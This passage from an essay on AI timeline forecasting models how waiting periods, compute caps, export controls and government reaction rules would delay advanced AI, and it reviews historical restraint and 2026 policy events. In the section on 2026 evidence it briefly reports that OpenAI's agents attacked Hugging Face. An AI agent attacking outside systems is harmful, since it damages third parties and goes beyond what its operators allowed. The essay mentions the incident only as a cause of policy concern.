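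In the results, the delay is 2.6 times the 14-day wait but 2.1 times the 60-day wait. That fits the calculation, which overestimates the effect of long waits because a long wait slows progress enough to reduce the newest model's lead over the one researchers can use.

The formula also implies that later milestones move further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates for two earlier milestones that follow this pattern:

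| Waiting period | Delay to the superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. He calls this assumption generous because Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models. All the estimates in the table come from versions of a model that had underestimated how much AI was speeding up research. A larger speed-up would make the delays longer, but they would grow much less than the speed-up because of the logarithm.

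Delaying training achieves much less than delaying use. Lifland estimates that holding back one large training run for six weeks, while research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Researchers keep finding better algorithms during the six weeks, and the company uses them as soon as the run begins. The proposal in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would therefore ban the use of a new model during testing but let the company keep training it.

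*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a compute cap as good as a waiting period or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when AI does more of the research. Leaving politics aside, the post recommends using both.

### Export controls on chips

The United States has used one lever since October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The rules set limits on how fast a chip could compute and exchange data with other chips. The month before the restrictions, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

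If those limits had stayed fixed, the gap would have widened every year. At the 1.49x yearly improvement in performance per dollar that Epoch AI measures, buyers elsewhere would get nearly five times as much computation for their money after four years. But the limits changed repeatedly. Nvidia designed slower chips for China, and U.S. officials banned some of them in 2023. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of a later chip, the H20, then allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200.

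Estimates still show a large gap between American and Chinese computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI clusters it could identify and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio between the two countries at about nine to one. Epoch AI's data covered only a fraction of the world's chips, so these figures don't show that the gap nearly doubled in a year.

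The ratio also doesn't measure the effect of the controls, since American companies would probably have bought more chips anyway. A modeller needs to estimate what China would have bought without the controls. Nvidia told investors in late 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had recently made up 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept a similar share of the world's compute, it would have two to three times as much compute as it has now.

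In recent years the training compute of leading models has grown about 5x a year, and if algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year. Having one-half to one-third as much compute then puts a company three to five months further behind, as long as it gets new algorithms at the same time as everyone else. If the shortage also slows Chinese research on algorithms, the controls cause a longer delay.

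The result is plausible when compared with other estimates. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. On the same assumptions, that corresponds to a lag of five to six months. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months.

These are delays to Chinese AI, not to the first AI of a given ability anywhere in the world. The controls may even have brought that first AI slightly closer, because American companies could buy the chips that China couldn't. A modeller who adds export controls has to specify whose AI the resulting date refers to.

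### How people respond to a policy

All of these estimates use relationships that modellers measured or guessed under past policies, so they are open to the Lucas critique. Lucas described the standard economic model of his time roughly as:

y<sub>t+1</sub> = F(y<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>, θ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is the policy, and θ is the set of numbers economists had fitted to past data. To evaluate a new policy, they changed x and left θ alone. Lucas argued that θ depends on what people expect the government to do. One of his examples was a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Companies that think a credit is temporary hurry to use it, while companies that expect one in every recession put off purchases until it comes. So the way companies respond to the first credit doesn't predict how they will respond once credits become regular.

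Lucas wanted economists to model people's aims and derive their behaviour from those aims, as Epoch AI did for investors in *GATE*. A simpler option is to run the model with the policy several times, assuming a different response each time. In a timeline model, θ includes numbers such as Gan's ε. Several responses could change the delay a great deal.

When a rule limits one input to AI research, companies may switch to research that needs less of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed an agreement that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a hundredth of what Grok-3 took in early 2025. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, considers how well such thresholds work when developers improve AI by using more computation to run it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that companies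 can use this extra computation to serve customers better or as part of a more complex training process. A timeline model fitted to years in which AI ability rose with training compute would overestimate how much a limit on training alone would delay progress.

A cap on all research compute is harder to get around, but companies would still drop their least useful experiments first, so a 10% cut would slow research by less than the average value of an experiment suggests. A cut from 64% to 15% would force them to drop useful experiments too, and nobody has data on cuts that deep.

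Another response could make the delay longer than the model predicts. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more compute, because they have more ideas to test. Allowing for this, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, compared with METR's guess of 80%. A modeller who credits the whole acceleration to AI will underestimate how much a cap slows research, because the cap prevents the increase in compute that produced part of the acceleration.

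Chips can accumulate during a pause. In Gan's model, compute quadruples in a year, so a company that pauses at the start and resumes a year later can repeat its original path by using an eighth of its compute for research instead of half. It then finishes exactly 12 months late. If it goes back to using half, it finishes after about 23 months, only five months late. A modeller who assumes that a 12-month pause causes a 12-month delay is therefore also assuming that a rule limits research after the pause. If buyers expected a long pause and cancelled their chip orders, fewer chips would accumulate and the company would make up less of the lost time.

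Unused algorithms can accumulate in the same way. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns of bursts of progress when a government approves delayed training runs, and prefers policies that also slow research on algorithms. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes the same criticism of the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement with China. Under that agreement, researchers would keep publishing algorithms that nobody was allowed to use, while more companies and countries acquired enough compute to use them. A company or country that broke the agreement could use the banned algorithms almost immediately.

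Other countries would respond as well. Some of China's past progress came from American work, and Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because its companies would have less capable American models to distil (train their own models on the outputs) and less advanced algorithms to steal. Simply extending China's past progress ignores this effect and would put China ahead of the United States four to eight months after an American pause begins. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the American frontier stopped advancing.

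The size of America's compute lead also affects how much it could slow down without falling behind. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable AI. An American company could then research at roughly half speed and still keep pace with its Chinese counterpart, but only if China doesn't change course. If the Chinese government saw a chance to lead, it might pool its companies' chips or spend far more on new ones, and neither response appears in the years of data behind these estimates.

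## Estimating how likely governments and companies are to change course

To turn estimates of how long each policy would delay AI into an unconditional date, a forecaster has to estimate how likely each policy is. In a forecast that covers many years, that probability should change over time, because governments respond to what AI does. A parliament that ignores AI in 2027 might pass an emergency law in 2028 after a serious cyberattack.

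### How a reaction rule works

A reaction rule is an equation that calculates how likely a decision is from other events in the model. For a timeline model it could be:

h = a + b × C + c × I

Here h is the chance that a government intervenes in a given year, C is the capability of the best AI, and I is the number of serious AI incidents in the past year. The modeller chooses a, b and c. In each simulated year, the model calculates h and draws at random whether the government acts, with probability h. If the government acts, the model cuts compute or slows research, as it would for a policy lever. This makes intervention an endogenous variable, although a, b and c are still exogenous.

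Economists have long used such rules for interest rates. In 1993 John Taylor showed that a short formula closely matched the rates that the US Federal Reserve had recently set:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds the level it can sustain. If inflation rises from 2% to 4% while the gap stays at zero, the interest rate given by the formula rises from 4% to 7%.

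Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, has published a forecast of its own interest rate since 2005. Before that, its economic forecasts assumed a constant rate, and later the rates that financial markets expected, even if its officials expected to set different ones. It now forecasts inflation, output and its own rate together. It draws a band around the rate forecast to show the uncertainty, publishes alternative paths for different economic conditions, and explains how much of a revision comes from its officials' judgement. Someone forecasting AI timelines could present the chance of intervention in the same way.

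An AI forecaster would have much less to go on than Norges Bank, though. Norges Bank is predicting its own decisions, has an inflation target to guide them, and makes about eight a year. Even with these advantages, central banks can be badly wrong. In 2011 Sweden's Riksbank, which also publishes forecasts of its own interest rate, expected the rate to be above 3% by 2014, but it was zero at the end of 2014. An AI forecaster has to predict other people's decisions, and no government has yet capped AI research, so nobody can fit b or c to past data.

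### An example with invented chances

Suppose AI passes through three stages, starting in January 2027, before it reaches a milestone. The chance that a government intervenes is 1% a year in the first stage, 5% in the second and 20% in the third. An intervention at any point delays the milestone by five years. The modeller doesn't know how fast AI will improve, and gives equal chances to stages of one, two, three, four or five years each.

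| Length of each stage | Milestone if nobody intervenes | Chance that a government intervenes first | Milestone after an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | End of 2029 | 25% | End of 2034 |
| 2 years | End of 2032 | 43% | End of 2037 |
| 3 years | End of 2035 | 57% | End of 2040 |
| 4 years | End of 2038 | 68% | End of 2043 |
| 5 years | End of 2041 | 76% | End of 2046 |

If nobody intervenes, the median date for the milestone is 2035. With the reaction rule, the milestone has a 49% chance of arriving by the end of 2037 and a 55% chance by the end of 2038, so the median moves to 2038.

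Governments in this example are least likely to act when AI improves fastest. Their chance of acting in any given year rises with capability, but they have only one year in the third stage in the fastest case, compared with five in the slowest. This is the reverse of the earlier example in which alarmed governments intervened mostly when AI improved quickly.

Very early dates become less likely if governments respond to how quickly AI is changing as well as to how capable it is. Suppose the third-stage chance is 60% when each stage lasts only a year. Intervention in the fastest case is then 62% likely, and the probability of the milestone by the end of 2029 falls from 15% to 7.5%. The median stays at 2038, because the fastest case produces the milestone by 2034 with or without an intervention. Someone who cares mainly about very early dates therefore needs to know whether governments react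 to AI's capability or to its speed of change.

### Whether fast progress provokes its own brakes

In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that faster AI progress creates more friction, which slows progress down again. A homeostatic system counteracts change, as the body does when its temperature rises.

Some of the friction comes from inside AI companies. A company with a suddenly popular product has to hire people for customer support, marketing and legal work, and Leicht expects the larger organisation to become worse at research. He considers this the weakest of the effects he describes. A chip shortage could matter more. The supply of chips in any year depends mostly on decisions made years earlier, so if AI becomes very useful, running it for customers takes chips away from research. If AI agents can work for twice as long and people use them twice as often,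 they need four times as much compute.

Leicht also expects a public backlash, and thinks a sudden change provokes a stronger one. He contrasts the mechanisation of weaving, which led to violent uprisings, with that of agriculture, which was slow enough for people to move to cities and find other work.

Only the backlash belongs in a reaction rule for governments. A modeller can represent the competition for chips by lowering the share of compute that goes to research, and strain inside companies by lowering researchers' productivity. Leicht doesn't estimate how many years any of this would add. He concedes that AI could overcome the friction if it sped up its own development enough, but he was sceptical because he didn't think a shortage of good engineers was holding companies back. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast in October 2026, largely because of AI, counts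 against that scepticism, because whatever friction existed by then had not cancelled the acceleration.

The evidence for the backlash is better. *Read the deal*, a report by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) on the White House's September meeting with AI executives, describes grassroots opposition to data centres from supporters of both American parties. ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, an interview with Leicht, covers the same protests and the possibility that even modest job losses could upend national politics. Local protests can delay data centres without any national law, so they may affect a timeline model's compute series before they affect its policy inputs.

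The opposing view is that competition makes governments speed up AI. In *AI 2027*, the American president supports the leading company through the disruption because China is close behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same pressure on companies, each of which would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Leicht replies that a president who ignored angry voters would lose power to a candidate who promised to regulate. He adds that a government worried about China would want its army to use the best AI, which would take chips away from research.

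By November 2026, Leicht expected the US government to try pacing AI development soon. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he writes that fast progress or repeated incidents could frighten politicians into acting, and that the "but China" argument is no longer enough to stop them, partly because America's lead is large. He fears that without a well-designed measure they would choose a blunt one, such as closing a company or banning new models. Interventions in timeline models may therefore need to be larger than the careful ones researchers propose.

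His argument about China is a reason to add the size of the lead to the reaction rule. A government whose companies are a year ahead can slow them down at little risk, while one whose companies are a month ahead may fund a crash programme. The modeller needs one equation for the chance of a slowdown and another for the chance of a crash programme, and fast progress can raise both chances.

The probabilities also differ between kinds of slowdown. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply that disputes much of Leicht's reasoning, reports that he thinks a full pause is unlikely because he expects it to appeal only to the more radical wings of both parties. Merging pausing and pacing into one "intervention" would hide this difference in probability, and the two have very different effects on compute.

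### Technologies that people held back

With no record of governments limiting AI research, forecasters can look at other technologies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists valuable technologies that people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Grace chose them based on her own guess at their economic value.

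She also uses penicillin to argue that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, yet nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, while infections killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. Nobody chose to hold penicillin back, though, so the delay doesn't help estimate how often governments intervene.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, collects a wider range of cases. In some, governments deliberately gave up a technology, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did with radiological weapons. Others have little to do with caution. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them, and weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had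 thought of it. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

The length of restraint varies enormously:

| What people held back | Who did it | How long it lasted | Why AI may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trials of strep A vaccines | The US drug regulator | About 30 years, from the 1970s to the 2000s | American companies need no permit to train an AI model |
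| Some experiments with recombinant DNA | Biologists | A moratorium of about seven months in 1974–75, followed by guidelines | The field was small and had few products to sell |
| Firearms in Japan | The Tokugawa government | 250 years by Maas's count | Japan was isolated from most foreign rivals |
| Nuclear weapons | Most of the states that started or considered a programme | Indefinitely in many cases | Other states already had the weapons |
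| Human cloning | Many countries, without a common agreement | Decades so far | Public aversion is unusually strong |

We can't estimate a yearly chance of intervention from these cases. Maas lists about 160 candidates, many of which need further study, but he was looking for restraint and didn't count the technologies that people developed at full speed. Restraint in 160 cases would be common if there were 300 dangerous technologies, but rare if there were 10,000. Maas argues that the true number of cases is probably higher, because weapons that nobody built leave few records and people later assume they would never have worked. That is plausible, but we would still need the total number of dangerous technologies to work out how often restraint happens.

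Nuclear weapons come closest to giving a rate at which states change course. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes, including those that states only considered, and most ended without a bomb. But states made almost all of those decisions after the first bomb was built in 1945. Forecasting the first superhuman AI researcher anywhere is like forecasting the first bomb, so the restraint of later countries is little help in predicting it. The same problem applies whenever one or two countries held back while others continued.

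Maas is also cautious about applying the record to AI. Technologies were easier to stop when they took many years to build and earned nothing along the way, when they belonged to a single institution, or when the public disliked them. AI companies sell every generation of their models, and several of them compete. Public dislike was weak when Maas wrote in 2022 but has grown since, which makes restraint somewhat more likely than his comparison implied. Still, governments have sometimes held back valuable technologies, so a yearly chance of zero for restraint is hard to defend.

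### Evidence from 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from AI company employees asking the US government to support pacing, has 1,386 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down on their own. The letter did not change any input to a timeline model, because it did not require signatories to use less compute or stop any research. But it is evidence that intervention is more likely, since politicians find it harder to dismiss a danger when the people building the technology describe it.

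In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for deciding that AI companies had to slow down: progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. His change of mind fits well with a reaction rule that has one term for progress and another for incidents, but it is only one decision, by the head of a company known for its concern about safety. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. This does not change compute or research speed, but such evaluators could later check whether companies obeyed a limit.

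Amodei (2026) went further in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants legislation to include a waiting period. Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period will apply to each model that advances the frontier, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

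These steps change inputs that a modeller can enter. The wait makes the AI that Anthropic's researchers use slightly older, and the training delay moves a block of compute to a later date. But the wait would delay advanced AI by only weeks, and the training delay by only days. In his estimate for the 14-day wait, Lifland assumes that Anthropic keeps it up throughout takeoff, whereas Anthropic describes it as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time. If a rival without a waiting period reaches a milestone first, the worldwide date for that milestone doesn't change.

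Anthropic's other choices may offset some of the delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race when it races to build the best AI in order to set an example. Nobody has measured that effect, but a modeller who includes only the waiting period assumes the effect is zero.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is evidence against a change of course. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The one-page agreement is voluntary and provides for internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It sets no limit on compute, spending or the use of AI in research, so it doesn't change any input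 to a timeline model.

The accord's effect on future policy is harder to judge. By presenting self-regulation as the answer, it probably makes a binding law less likely in the next few months. But it refers vaguely to future laws, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that in December the administration and the companies agreed on an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside auditors. Once auditors are in place, a government could enforce a limit more easily. Lifland and colleagues argue that the United States could already require companies to pace AI with "essentially no further preparation", so a model shouldn't automatically add a year between a decision to do so and its effect.

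The European Union has amended its AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The postponement doesn't change how much compute companies have for research, so it has no direct effect on a forecast of the automated coder. It could matter in a model whose milestone is an effect on the economy, because European businesses can adopt some systems sooner, or in a model where revenue pays for more chips. A reaction rule that only adds restrictions leaves out the possibility that governments loosen a restriction before it takes effect, as the EU did here.

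These events make intervention seem somewhat more likely than it did at the start of 2026, but they don't show how much more likely. Concern rose quickly after the Hugging Face incident, yet no government responded by limiting research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, though its outlook on restraint is fairly pessimistic. If political will can change that much, a year without intervention is weak evidence about later years.

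### Whether forecasters should leave these probabilities out

The main argument for leaving out the chance of intervention is that forecasters can't estimate it well. The AI Futures Project, for example, gives a wide range of 5–20% for something like Plan A. A forecast that includes a guess about what a minister will decide would also confuse the minister, so the conditional date is the right headline for that reader.

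Someone planning a career or a power station needs an unconditional date, so a forecast that takes policy as given is the wrong headline for them. Even a rough guess about policy can be better than ignoring it. In the three-stage example, lowering the third-stage chance from 20% a year to 10% gives a median of 2037, and raising it to 40% gives 2040. All three guesses give a later date than 2035, the result of ignoring policy, even though the highest guess is four times the lowest. This advantage disappears if a crash programme is as likely as a slowdown and would move the date by as much, so the forecaster has to estimate both.

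A modeller can serve both kinds of reader by publishing the conditional date first and then, separately, the reaction rule with its yearly chances, which readers can change. This would also make disagreements easier to locate, because two forecasters could share a model of the technology and differ only in the numbers for politics. They could test some of those numbers by forecasting smaller decisions that governments make often, such as changes to export licences or delays to planned rules. Repeated failure would be a good reason to distrust the chances they give for an emergency law, though success wouldn't prove that they could predict one.

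Estimating the chance of intervention matters little for a milestone expected within months. If a forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without intervention, a 5% chance of intervention during the year can lower that by at most three percentage points, to 57%. Over ten years, a 5% chance each year gives a 40% chance of at least one intervention, which is too large to leave out of a forecast for the late 2030s.
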